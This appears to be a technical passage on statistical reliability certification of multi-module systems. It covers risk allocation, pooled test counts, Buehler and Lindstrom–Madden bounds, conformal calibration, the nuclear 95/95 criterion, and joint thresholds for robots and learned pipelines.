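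A module that changes after each round of tests needs a new certificate each time. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a scheme for monitoring systems that retrieve documents, lets the confidence share of each new attempt depend on everything that happened earlier, but not on that attempt's own outcome. Every attempt uses up part of the budget, even if the engineer discards its result. If there will be at most R attempts, each can receive δ/R. If there is no limit, attempt number r can receive 6δ/(π²r²), which sums to δ over infinitely many attempts. With a budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The number of clean runs needed grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the share, so the tenth certificate needs only 2.7 times as many as a single certificate with the whole 5%.

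### Risk allocation in control

Since at least 2008, control engineers have studied how to divide a failure budget, which they call risk allocation. They start from a chance constraint, which requires a vehicle or other controlled system to stay within its limits with at least a given probability. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) give the example of a racing car that has to reach its goal as fast as possible with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Leaving a narrow safety margin from the wall shortens the path at a corner, but on a straight it adds risk without saving time. A good driver therefore takes most of the permitted risk at the corners.

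To compute such a plan, Ono and colleagues use the union bound to split the overall risk limit into separate limits for each constraint at each time step. Each limit determines a safety margin, and the planner chooses the limits together with the path. If there are no obstacles and the schedule is fixed, this is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently. Earlier methods gave every constraint the same limit and produced more cautious plans. The principle is the same as in the test-cost problem, with travel time in place of money.

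The original method of Ono and Williams alternates between adjusting the risk shares and finding the best control sequence for them. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* uses a market-based procedure to extend the approach to several agents.

Choosing the shares during operation takes more computation than fixing them in advance. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, note that fixed shares stay the same whether an obstacle is near or far away. But optimising the shares together with the controller's rule for reacting to disturbances is too hard to do directly, so they let the controller choose from a short list of rules computed in advance.

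Ono and colleagues deal only with the failure layer. They assume that the disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution with known parameters, so there is no test sample that could be unrepresentative and no δ to divide.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) also accounts for confidence levels. In its example, a controller predicts the output of a simulated system four steps ahead. Calafiore uses 120 calibration runs to set a margin for the prediction error at each step, and the controller applies the largest input that keeps the predicted output plus the margin below a limit. The paper compares three ways of dividing a total failure budget of 22% among the steps.

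| Failure shares over the four steps | Confidence | Mean input | Mean probability of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 92.6% | 0.349 | 1.7% |
| 5.5% at every step | 91.0% | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 92.6% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

Larger shares at the later steps allow narrower margins there, so the controller can operate closer to the limit, and it exceeds the limit more often. All three divisions have the same certified bound of 22%, and in every case the controller exceeds the limit far less often than that. The engineer can therefore choose between them based on how much performance is wanted and how much risk is acceptable within the bound.

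## Can pooled test counts give a tighter bound than dividing the confidence?

Pooled counts give a tighter bound if the modules' test campaigns are independent of one another. For the car, 1,000 clean runs of each module then support a system bound of 0.30% at 95% confidence, compared with 1.23% from the Bonferroni split. The split is looser because it adds three module bounds of 0.409%, which allows for all three modules failing that often at once. If they did, the probability that all 3,000 independent runs would be clean is about 5 in a million. A bound at 95% confidence only has to allow for failure rates that would produce such a good result with a probability of at least 5%.

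### Buehler's method

The general method comes from *Confidence Intervals for the Product of Two Binomial Parameters* (Buehler, 1957), which studied the product of two small failure probabilities, each estimated from its own tests. This product is the probability that a system with two redundant parts fails, if the parts fail independently. Many confidence limits are possible for the product, but Buehler showed that there is a unique best one once the statistician has ranked the possible test results from best to worst.

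For any system built from tested modules, the method has three steps:

1. Before the tests, rank all possible results from best to worst, for example by the total number of violations.
2. After the tests, go through every possible combination of violation probabilities p₁, …, pₖ for the k modules. Discard a combination if it gives a result at least as good as the observed one a probability below δ.
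3. Among the remaining combinations, find the one with the highest system failure probability. That probability is the bound.

The bound can be false only if step 2 discards the true combination. Step 2 discards it only when, under the true probabilities, a result at least as good as the observed one has probability below δ. The tests produce such a result with probability at most δ, so the bound has confidence 1 − δ. With a single module, the method reduces to the Clopper–Pearson bound.

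*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives a modern proof and shows that no other limit respecting the same ranking of results is tighter. A limit respects the ranking if a better result never yields a worse limit.

### Clean tests of a series system

For a series system with no observed violations, step 3 has a simple solution, which Mirnyi and Solovyev published in 1964. Let module i have nᵢ clean runs and let qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ be its probability of meeting its specification. If the modules fail independently in use, the system works with probability R = q₁ · … · qₖ. The engineer looks for the smallest R that satisfies

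q₁^n₁ · … · qₖ^nₖ ≥ δ.

Let n be the smallest of the nᵢ. No qᵢ exceeds 1, so raising it to a higher power cannot increase it, and the left side is at most R^n. Therefore R^n ≥ δ, and

R ≥ δ^(1/n).

This is the limit for the least-tested module alone, so adding modules with at least n clean runs each does not raise it. In the worst case, the least-tested module causes all the failures and the others are perfect. For the car, the system's failure bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.299%.

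Gnedenko and colleagues explain the result by imagining that technicians had assembled the tested parts into complete systems before testing them. With 1,000 parts of the scarcest type, they could have built 1,000 systems, and none would have failed. Any leftover parts could not form a complete system, so they add no information about how a system would behave. The argument assumes that assembly does not make the parts less reliable.

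The same reasoning applies to a system that uses several copies of one part. If a car needs four identical sensors and 1,000 tests of that sensor type produced no failures, the tested sensors are enough for only 250 cars. The failure bound then rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/250), or 1.19%. Gnedenko and colleagues also prove that when no test fails, no valid bound can be tighter than Mirnyi and Solovyev's.

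Even with two modules, pooling test counts gives a much tighter bound than dividing the confidence. In an example by Li, one component passes all six of its tests and another passes all eight. At 90% confidence, the pooled lower bound on the system's reliability is 0.1^(1/6), or 68.1%, while multiplying two Bonferroni limits gives 41.7%.

### Dropping the assumption of independent failures in use

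Mirnyi and Solovyev's derivation assumes both that the test campaigns are independent and that the modules fail independently in use.

The assumption about failures in use is unnecessary if the engineer bounds the sum of the violation probabilities, s = p₁ + … + pₖ. By the union bound, this sum limits the probability that any module breaks its specification, however the failures are related. The derivation is short. With n clean runs per module, step 3 now asks for the largest s that satisfies

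[(1 − p₁) · … · (1 − pₖ)]^n ≥ δ.

For a given sum, the product in brackets is largest when all the pᵢ are equal, because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. The left side is therefore at most (1 − s/k)^(nk), and solving for s gives

s ≤ k · (1 − δ^(1/(nk))).

For three modules, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.2994%, or 0.2991% when failures in use are independent. As a check, suppose the violation probabilities add up to 0.30%. If one module accounts for all of it, the campaigns are clean with probability 0.997^1000, or 4.96%. If each module has 0.10%, the probability is 0.999^3000, or 4.97%. Both are just below 5%, so a total of 0.30% is just large enough to rule out.

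If the numbers of runs differ, a slightly looser version is easier to use. Since p is never more than −ln(1 − p), the sum is at most ln(1/δ)/n, where n is again the smallest number of runs. This limit does not depend on k. With a hundred modules and 1,000 clean runs each, the pooled bound is still 0.30%, while the Bonferroni split gives about 76%. The engineer still has to add the residual r to either bound to cover failures that no module causes.

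Pooling also reduces the number of test runs needed. The client who wants a failure bound of 1% at 95% confidence needs 300 clean runs of each of the three modules, instead of 1,227 under equal shares. With a hundred modules, 300 clean runs of each are still enough, so the total falls from 7.6 million runs to 30,000. A smaller set of runs is also more likely to be entirely clean. If each of the three modules has a true violation probability of 0.01%, the chance that every run is clean is 91% for the 900 pooled runs and 69% for the 3,681 runs under equal shares.

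The saving is possible because the engineer no longer certifies each module's share of the failure budget. After 300 clean runs of each module, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the total failure probability is below 1%, but not that perception's alone is below 0.33%. If the client also needs that guarantee, perhaps to reuse the perception module in another car, the longer test campaign is still needed.

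### Pooling when some runs show violations

When campaigns have equal length, the natural ranking is by the total number of violations, x. The engineer treats all nk runs as one large sample, computes the Clopper–Pearson bound for x violations in nk runs, and multiplies it by k.

This step needs justification because the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes the same violation probability on every run, and the modules differ. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) proves that the upper Clopper–Pearson limit remains valid for the average of unequal probabilities at any confidence level of 75% or more, except when all runs or all but one are violations. The limit is also optimal in Buehler's sense. Multiplying the limit on the average by k gives a limit on the sum.

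The proof uses a 1956 theorem by Hoeffding, which shows that, for a fixed average probability, a count well below its expected value is most probable when all the probabilities are equal. The equal case is therefore the worst one. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) uses the same theorem to derive a compact formula that covers all confidence levels. Both results require independent runs.

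When violations are rare, a Poisson limit is simpler than the exact one and almost identical to it. Let λ be the mean at which a Poisson variable is x or less with probability δ. The sum of the violation probabilities is then at most λ/n. At 95% confidence, this bound is about 3.0/n for no violations, 4.7/n for one and 6.3/n for two. With 1,000 runs per module, the bounds are 0.30%, 0.47% and 0.63%. At the usual confidence levels, the Poisson limit is slightly higher than the exact one, so it is conservative.

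When campaigns differ in length, n has to be the smallest number of runs, and λ/n can then be very conservative because it treats every violation as if it came from the least-tested module. Suppose perception and control each have 1,000 clean runs, while planning has 5 violations in 10,000 runs. The total count of 5 gives λ = 10.5 and a bound of 1.05%. The Bonferroni split gives a tighter bound of 0.94% because it uses all 10,000 of planning's runs.

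### The Lindstrom–Madden method

Reliability engineers had a practical answer to unequal campaigns by the early 1960s. The Lindstrom–Madden method replaces the module tests with one imaginary test of the whole system:

1. Multiply the modules' observed success rates to estimate the system's reliability.
2. Take the smallest number of tests of any module as the number of system tests, n.
3. Multiply n by the estimated failure probability to get an equivalent number of failures, which need not be a whole number.
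4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson limit for that many failures in n tests, using the beta distribution if the number is fractional.

*Calculation of lower confidence bounds on system reliability* (Michalowicz, 1984) gives an example with three components, tested 25, 50 and 63 times, whose estimated joint reliability is 96%. The method treats them as one system with 1 failure in 25 tests, which gives a lower limit of 85.3% at 90% confidence.

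The equivalent number of failures is the average number of systems that would contain a failed part if technicians combined the test results at random into n complete systems. This average is a plausible basis for a limit but doesn't prove the limit valid, and Gnedenko and colleagues write that engineers at first regarded the method as a heuristic.

In the 1970s Sudakov connected the Lindstrom–Madden method to Buehler's method. If results are ranked by estimated system reliability, Buehler's exact limit lies between two Clopper–Pearson limits. The lower one uses the equivalent number of failures, which can be fractional, as Lindstrom and Madden do, and the upper one rounds that number down. The Lindstrom–Madden limit is therefore conservative, and exact when the equivalent number of failures is whole.

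Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for optimal confidence limits for series systems*, simplified Sudakov's proof and extended it to other rankings. In one of their examples, three subsystems were tested 10, 12 and 30 times, and only the second failed, in 3 of its tests. The estimated system reliability is 75%, so the method assumes 2.5 failures in 10 tests, which gives a lower limit of 50.0% at 90% confidence. They also tightened the upper bound on Buehler's limit for the system by considering every subsystem, not just the least-tested one. The second subsystem's 3 failures in 12 tests give an upper bound of 52.5%, so Buehler's limit lies between 50.0% and 52.5%.

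The Bonferroni split gives a much weaker bound on these data. At 96.67% confidence each, the three subsystems have reliabilities of at least 71%, 45% and 89%. Multiplying these gives a lower bound of 28% on system reliability, but assumes that the subsystems fail independently in use. Adding the three failure bounds avoids that assumption but lowers the bound to 5%. The pooled count of 3 failures in 52 tests gives about 35%, also without assuming independence in use.

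Eleven years later, in *Theory and counterexamples for confidence limits on system reliability*, Harris and Soms (1991) presented counterexamples to some of this theory's results, including results from Sudakov, Winterbottom and their own earlier work. Their numerical examples for two-component series systems show that the results do hold at the confidence levels used in practice. An engineer who uses the method at an unusually low confidence level should check the limit directly.

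### Use in weapons assessment

The method became part of Maximus, a larger procedure for systems whose parts are too expensive to test often. A working group on nuclear weapons reliability, set up by the US Departments of Defense and Energy, developed Maximus. The procedure reduces a circuit diagram step by step to a single component. The Lindstrom–Madden rule replaces each series of components with one equivalent component that has its own number of tests and failures, and another rule does the same for redundant components. *Lower confidence bounds on system reliability using component data*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the resulting limits as approximate, but conservative at the confidence levels of interest.

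The rule for redundant components relies heavily on the components failing independently in use. Michalowicz applies it to three components in parallel, with no failures in 10 tests, two in 20 and one in 30. Maximus converts these 60 tests into the equivalent of about 1,192 failure-free tests of the whole group, which gives a reliability of 99.8% at 90% confidence. If the components tend to fail together, the tests do not support that conclusion.

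*Comparison of three methods for calculating lower confidence limits on system reliability* (1985) simulated 20 example systems to compare Maximus with a Bayesian method and the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed test results to measure how much the estimated system reliability varies. For moderate to large series systems of reliable components, Maximus was generally best when there were few tests per component, and the Bayesian method was generally best when there were more test data. The bootstrap was generally best for highly reliable systems with redundancy.

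The bootstrap has a serious weakness after clean tests. Resampling a record without failures never produces one, so 2 successes in 2 tests are treated the same as 100 in 100. *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping* (Leemis, 2006) describes this problem and corrects it with a prior distribution for any component with a perfect record, but the answer then depends on the prior. In an example where one of three components has a perfect record, the 95% lower limit ranges from 72.5% to 78.3% under different priors.

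### How the ranking affects the bound

Buehler's method is optimal only for a given ranking of the test results, and Gnedenko and colleagues describe the choice of the best ranking as an open problem. The choice can change the bound substantially. In the example with 5 violations in 10,000 planning runs, ranking by the total count gave a bound of 1.05%. The engineer could instead have ranked results by the sum of the observed violation rates, which is 0.05% here. A single violation in perception or control would by itself make the sum at least 0.1%, so the only results at least as good as the observed one have no violations in perception or control and at most 5 in planning. With this ranking, Buehler's bound is 0.32%, and the Lindstrom–Madden approximation gives 0.39%.

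The engineer can't try several rankings after the tests and report the smallest bound at full confidence. Li notes that if a set of rankings is fixed in advance and δ is divided among them, the smallest of their bounds is valid. This is again a Bonferroni split, but among rankings instead of modules.

Optimal confidence intervals can also get longer when the estimated reliability rises, as examples in *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) show. The Lindstrom–Madden method has a related defect because it uses only the smallest number of tests and the estimated reliability. Gnedenko and colleagues give two cases in which the first component passes all 10 of its tests. The second component fails 2 of 20 tests in one case and 10 of 100 in the other. Its observed failure rate is 10% in both, and the method gives the same lower limit of 60.6% at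 95% confidence, even though the second case provides much more evidence.

Except in special cases, a computer has to search for the worst combination in step 3, and an incomplete search makes the system look too reliable. In Li's example with six and eight clean tests, reliabilities of 85% and 85% satisfy the constraint and give a system reliability of 72.25%. A search that stopped there would report 72.25% as the lower limit and miss the true minimum of 68.1%. Suppose the components' real reliabilities are 80% and 90%, so that the system's is 72%. All the tests would then be clean with probability 11.3%, and the reported limit would be false each time. At the stated confidence of 90%, the limit should be false at most 10% of the time.

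Li's algorithm avoids this by dividing the range of possible reliabilities into cells and discarding a cell only after proving it cannot contain a worse case. An engineer can stop it at any time and still report a valid but looser limit. It took less than a third of a second on each of four test problems with one or two components, but Li says the main unsolved difficulty is that computation grows with the number of components.

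### Dependent tests and missing counts

Pooling fails if the test campaigns are not independent. Suppose the engineer scores all three modules on the same 1,000 runs, and the modules always fail together, on 0.2% of runs. Their violation probabilities add up to 0.6%, but the probability of seeing no failures in the tests is 0.998^1000, or 13.5%. A stated limit of 0.30% on the sum would then be false in 13.5% of campaigns instead of at most 5%.

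With shared runs, the engineer should count the runs on which at least one module breaks its specification. The Clopper–Pearson bound for that count limits the probability of any violation, without assuming anything about dependence between modules. After 1,000 clean shared runs, the bound is again 0.30%. It is correct in the example, since only 0.2% of runs contain a violation.

A second obstacle is that pooling requires the original counts, but a supplier may provide only ε and δ. Michalowicz describes how to reconstruct equivalent counts when both the estimated reliability and its lower limit are known. For example, an estimate of 99.5% with a lower limit of 93.2% at 90% confidence corresponds to 36.8 tests with 0.17 failures. The limit alone is not enough, because many combinations of tests and failures produce the same limit. The reconstruction also makes no sense if the supplier obtained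 the bound by another method, such as setting a threshold on calibration data. For components with only a stated reliability, Michalowicz assumes an essentially infinite number of tests, so any error in the supplier's figure directly affects the result.

Even without counts or independence, the engineer can sometimes avoid dividing δ. Suppose each of the three modules has a bound at 95% confidence. The bound for the module with the largest true violation probability is correct with probability at least 95%. When it is correct, no module's violation probability exceeds the largest of the three stated bounds, so the sum is at most three times that largest bound. The engineer can therefore use this bound on the sum at 95% confidence without knowing which module has the largest true violation probability.

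Three bounds of 0.30% at 95% confidence therefore give a system bound of 0.90% at 95%, whereas the sum rule guarantees only 85% for the same figure. The methods compare as follows for the car, with 1,000 runs per module and 95% confidence for the system:

| Method | Independence needed | No violations | One violation | Two violations in one module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni split | None | 1.23% | 1.42% | 1.59% |
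| Three times the largest bound | None | 0.90% | 1.42% | 1.88% |
| Pooled count, bound on the sum | Between test campaigns | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| Lindstrom–Madden | Between test campaigns and in use | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |

Multiplying the largest bound works well when the modules' bounds are similar and badly when one is much larger than the rest. As with rankings, the engineer has to choose the method before seeing the results.

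The same reasoning simplifies acceptance tests in which each module's share of the allowed failure probability is fixed in advance. If the total violation probability exceeds the client's limit, at least one module must exceed its share. When every module has to pass its own test at 95% confidence, that module has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the system has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. Showing that the system meets the client's 1% target then takes 898 clean runs per module instead of 1,227, even if the test campaigns are dependent.

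## How can the thresholds of several modules be calibrated together?

An engineer can set a module's margin from test data, as with a tolerance limit, instead of fixing the margin in advance and counting violations. The margin is then a threshold that the module's error should rarely exceed. Engineers call this method calibration, and a threshold's coverage is the probability that the error on a new run stays within it.

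All of a system's thresholds must hold on the same run. An engineer who calibrates each module separately has to divide both the failure budget and the confidence budget among the modules. A single calibration can cover all the modules if the engineer records them on the same runs. For 95% joint coverage at 95% confidence, 59 runs are then enough for any number of modules.

### Setting the threshold of one module

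The standard method is conformal calibration, which has three steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong the module was on a run, such as its largest distance error in metres.
2. Compute the score on n runs that played no part in training the module.
3. Sort the scores and use one of the highest as the threshold.

The coverage depends on which runs are in the calibration data. Under a calibration-conditional guarantee, the coverage is at least 1 − ε with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of those runs.

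To derive it, suppose the threshold is the r-th largest of the n scores. Let Q be the score that exactly a share ε of all runs exceed. The coverage is too low only if the threshold lies below Q, which happens when at most r − 1 calibration scores exceed Q. Each score exceeds Q with probability ε, independently of the others, so

P(coverage below 1 − ε) = Σ C(n, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(n − j), where j runs from 0 to r − 1.

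The engineer chooses n and r so that this sum is at most δ. The same sum appears in the Clopper–Pearson bound, because a threshold at the r-th largest score leaves r − 1 runs above it, which correspond to the violations in a test campaign with r − 1 violations. Equivalently, the coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters n − r + 1 and r.

For ε = δ = 5%, the sum gives these requirements:

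- Largest score (r = 1): 0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n = 59.
- Second-largest score (r = 2): 0.95^n + n · 0.05 · 0.95^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05, so n = 93.
- Third-largest score (r = 3): the sum gains the term n(n − 1)/2 · 0.05² · 0.95^(n − 2), so n = 124.

Many conformal methods instead set the threshold at the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up and counted from the smallest, where α is the permitted failure rate. This guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets. With n = 100 runs and α = 10%, the threshold is the tenth-largest score, and the binomial sum gives a 45% chance that the true failure rate is above 10%. Using the fifth-largest score reduces that chance to 2.4%. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) similarly uses a stricter internal level for a robot's obstacle detection,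 so that the coverage reaches its target with probability 1 − δ.

### Three designs for joint coverage

Suppose a client wants all modules to stay within their thresholds on at least 95% of runs, at 95% confidence. Three designs meet this requirement, with very different numbers of calibration runs:

| Design | Two modules | Three modules | Ten modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, split budgets | 146 | 244 | 1,058 |
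| Joint tolerance limits | 93 | 124 | 311 |
| One threshold on the largest scaled score | 59 | 59 | 59 |

If two modules have separate thresholds, each gets half of the allowed failure probability and half of the allowed probability that the guarantee is wrong. Each module therefore needs 97.5% coverage at 97.5% confidence, which takes ln(0.025)/ln(0.975) runs, or 146 after rounding up.

Joint tolerance limits set the thresholds of all the modules from the same n runs. Pál and Makai (2002) describe the procedure in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*. The engineer fixes an order for the modules, say perception and then control. The largest perception error in the n runs becomes the perception threshold. The engineer then sets that run aside and uses the largest control error in the remaining n − 1 runs as the control threshold. A third module's threshold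 would be its largest error in the remaining n − 2 runs.

The required numbers of runs are the same as for the second-largest and third-largest scores of a single module, because each step cuts off one run in both cases. The perception threshold keeps a fraction of all future runs, and this fraction is distributed like the coverage of the largest of n scores. The n − 1 remaining runs are a random sample of the runs that pass this threshold, so the fraction of those that the control threshold keeps is distributed like the coverage of the largest of n − 1 scores. The joint coverage is the product of these two fractions.

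The second-largest score of one module can be found in the same way, by removing the run with the largest score and taking the largest of the remaining n − 1 scores. Its coverage is a product of the same two random fractions, so it has the same distribution, and the threshold also requires 93 runs. A third step raises the requirement to 124 runs in both cases.

The third design divides each module's error by a fixed scale, such as the error's typical size, and keeps only the largest scaled error from each run. If q is the threshold for this largest error, a module with scale c gets the threshold c · q. All modules stay within their thresholds exactly when the largest scaled error is at most q. This reduces the problem to calibrating one module, which takes 59 runs.

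Using the largest scaled error can make some thresholds wider than necessary. Suppose the scales are 0.1 m for distance errors and 0.1 m/s for speed errors, and the largest errors in 59 runs are 0.6 m and 0.3 m/s. The largest scaled error is 6, so the thresholds are 0.6 m and 0.6 m/s. The speed threshold is twice the largest speed error in the data. Joint tolerance limits would give a speed threshold of at most 0.3 m/s on the same data, but the engineer would need 34 more runs for the same confidence.

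Extra runs also help with a single threshold. With the 244 runs that three separate thresholds require, the engineer could set q at the seventh-largest scaled error instead of the largest.

### The 95/95 criterion in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long faced the same problem. To simulate accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant, they run computer codes many times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs. US regulations require the analyst to conclude "with high probability" that the reactor is safe. In practice, this has come to mean 95% coverage at 95% confidence, or 95/95. One safety limit is a temperature of 1200 °C for the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. In *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, Kloos and Pointner (2016) state the requirement that the peak temperature stay below this limit with at least 95% probability.

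Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 how to set tolerance limits from sorted data without assuming a particular distribution, and Abraham Wald extended the method to several variables in 1943. *Statistical aspects of best estimate method* (Guba, Makai and Pál, 2003) reformulated Wald's result for nuclear safety. A patent, *Sequential embedding statistical analysis for multidimensional tolerance limits*, applies this work to the peak cladding temperature, the greatest local oxidation of the cladding and the oxidation across the core in a coolant accident. Setting upper limits on all three outputs requires 124 runs.

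An analyst who only has to show that the outputs stay within fixed regulatory limits needs fewer than 124 runs. As with modules scored on shared runs, one joint count of violations is enough, so 59 runs with no violations support a 95/95 claim for any number of outputs. The analyst needs 124 runs only if the report must also give limits taken from the data. Pál and Makai recommend the counting method, which they call the sign test.

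They also show why exceedances must be counted jointly across outputs. In a simulated sample of 100 runs with two outputs, each output exceeded its limit twice, but on different runs, so four runs had an exceedance. At 95% confidence, each output considered separately stays within its limit on at least 93.8% of runs, while both do so together on at least 91.1%. Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, interpret the regulations differently, as a separate 95% requirement for each output. Under that reading, the 93.8% figures would apply, so analysts have to settle what the regulator means before choosing a method.

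Pál and Makai argue in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), as they did in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005), that the 95/95 criterion is not repeatable. They drew 1,000 samples of 59 values from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile is 27.7. The largest value in a sample ranged from 22 to 132. It was above the 95th percentile in about 940 samples, close to the expected 952, so the stated confidence was correct, but two analysts who follow the same procedure may report very different limits.

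Pál and Makai also object that a repeated analysis gives a larger maximum half of the time. They acknowledge that this is true for any continuous random variable, so it is not a defect specific to 95/95. The wide spread is the stronger objection. Hessling (2016), in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, likewise finds that the sampling uncertainty of such a limit can reach 100%. He also argues that the method wastes information, because analysts know more about a model's inputs than Wilks assumed about experimental data.

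The limits are also conservative on average. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) measures how much the limits overestimate the 95th percentile of a normal distribution, relative to that percentile's distance from the mean. The third column of the table gives the results. The last column uses the same numbers of runs with the skewed distribution of Pál and Makai and a safety limit of 40. Such a system exceeds the safety limit on only 0.9% of runs, when 5% is permitted, but with 59 runs it fails the test about 40% of the time.

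| Score used as the limit | Runs | Average overestimate | Chance that the acceptable system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 41% | 60% |
| Second-largest | 93 | 29% | 81% |
| Third-largest | 124 | 24% | 91% |
| Fourth-largest | 153 | 21% | 95% |
| Fifth-largest | 181 | 19% | 98% |

Hallee and Metzroth recommend 153 runs because further runs add little benefit. In *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems*, Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues (2014) object that the 95/95 methods assume the simulated responses are identical to those of the real reactor, and more runs do not address that objection.

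### Joint thresholds in learned pipelines

Recent work applies the largest-score design to chains of neural networks. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, calibrated a three-stage language system that finds names in a text, links them to database entries and assigns each a type. With 1,000 calibration texts and a target of 90%, all three stages were within their thresholds on these shares of the test texts:

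| Calibration | Joint coverage |
|---|---|
| Each stage separately at 90% | 86.5% |
| Bonferroni split | 93.4% |
| One threshold on the largest score | 96.4% |

Separate calibration clearly missed the target, but the other two methods are harder to compare. Kotte presents the higher coverage as an advantage. However, an efficient method's coverage should be just above 90%, and Kotte's theorem gives the largest-score method an upper limit of 90.1%, which applies only if scores rarely tie. Coverage also exceeded the 95% target, at 96.4%, which suggests that many texts had the same score. With a target of 80%, the largest-score method reached only 76.6%. The experiment therefore supports calibrating the stages jointly, but not the claim that the largest-score method is more efficient than the Bonferroni split.

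The joint coverage is also an average over easy and hard texts. On the easiest four-fifths, every method covered all stages every time. On the hardest fifth, the largest-score method covered all stages for 82% of texts, the Bonferroni split for 67% and separate calibration for 30%.

Joint data matter even more when the modules' errors combine into one quantity. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026) simulates a navigating robot that predicts its future state from the estimates of two modules, each correctly calibrated on its own. When the robot combines their uncertainties as if the errors were independent, coverage of its future state ranges from 99.98% at a correlation of −0.9 to 86.46% at a correlation of +0.9, against a target of 95%. Positive dependence lowers coverage here, unlike in a series system, because errors in the same direction add up.

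Estimating the correlation from joint data brought coverage back to about 95% in both cases. Coverage was within two percentage points of the target in over 92% of repeated trials with 250 calibration samples, and in nearly all trials with 1,000. A bound valid for any correlation needed no joint data, but it made the robot stop unnecessarily when the errors were negatively correlated. The correlation method summarises dependence in a covariance matrix, so it can fail if the errors depend on each other in a more complicated way. A threshold on the combined error would not require a covariance matrix to capture the dependence.

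### Calibrating all of a robot's options at once

The largest-score design is most useful when a system has hundreds of thresholds. Bray and Cheng (2026), in *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?*, study robots made of wheeled units that can dock, split up and join other teams. In this study, "module" means one of these units. A weak wheel may go unnoticed while healthy units pull it along, then become a problem only after the robot splits. The robot therefore has to use a 12-second test drive of its current shape to predict how well every shape it could form would move.

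An episode consists of one test drive and all the predictions based on it, about 20 shapes in ten directions each. For every prediction, the method computes an estimate of the shape's capability and a spread that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Bray and Cheng then calibrate in three steps:

1. In each of 100 simulated calibration episodes, find the worst overestimate, measured in units of its spread.
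2. With α = 10%, take the tenth-largest of these 100 numbers as the margin q.
3. In a new episode, use the estimate minus q times its spread as the lower bound for each shape and direction.

All the bounds in a new episode are simultaneously correct with probability at least 90%, on average over calibration sets. The robot can therefore pick the most promising shape after seeing the bounds. If Bray and Cheng had divided the 10% equally among 200 separate bounds, each would have been allowed a 0.05% chance of error, and a finite margin at that level would have required at least 1,999 calibration episodes.

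At least one bound was too high in 12.5% of the 1,050 test episodes, compared with the nominal 10%. Chance could explain the difference, because with 100 calibration episodes the beta distribution gives a probability of about 18% that the true rate is 12.5% or more. But Bray and Cheng disclose that the calibration episodes came from the training pipeline instead of the planned calibration set, so a mismatch between calibration and test episodes is also possible. To have at least 95% confidence in the 10% limit, they would have needed to use the fifth-largest number instead of the tenth-largest.

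In 0.95% of the episodes, the robot made an unsafe commitment, meaning it approved a shape for a job that the shape could not do. Most bounds that were too high did not lead to an unsafe commitment, because the job's demand must also lie between the true capability and the bound. The method still approved 95.3% of the capable shapes in difficult cases, compared with 84.7% for the best earlier method. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

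Bray and Cheng also prove a bound for merging teams that they tested separately. The probability that the merged robot's bound is too high is at most the sum of the teams' calibration errors, the error of a margin for the new shape, and two probabilities that the physical model is wrong. This is another version of the sum rule, with the last two terms serving as the residual r. In the experiments, however, they set the margin for merged robots from earlier simulated merges rather than from the formula. A bound was too high for 0.41% of team pairs in the main simulator and for 2.87% in an independently written one.

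### Several kinds of risk

A threshold on the largest error works because raising it can only reduce the number of violations. A more general method from 2021, risk-controlling prediction sets, relies on the same property to limit an average loss, such as the share of obstacles that a detector misses. The engineer starts from the most cautious setting and relaxes it step by step, as long as an upper confidence bound on the loss stays below the limit. The final setting can be too risky only if the bound was false at the point where the true loss reaches the limit. Because this is a single event, the method can use the whole δ however many steps there are. If the loss is simply whether any module exceeded its threshold, the method gives the same numbers as before, including 59 runs for the largest score.

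Some risks pull in opposite directions. If a car brakes at weaker signs of an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but also brakes more often for no reason. A client may want to limit both. Learn then Test, another method from 2021, treats this as a problem of multiple testing:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the possible settings of all thresholds.
2. For each setting and each risk, compute the probability of seeing so few violations if the true risk were exactly at its limit. This is the p-value.
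3. Keep the largest p-value for each setting.
4. Certify a setting if this value is at most the setting's share of δ, and then use any certified setting.

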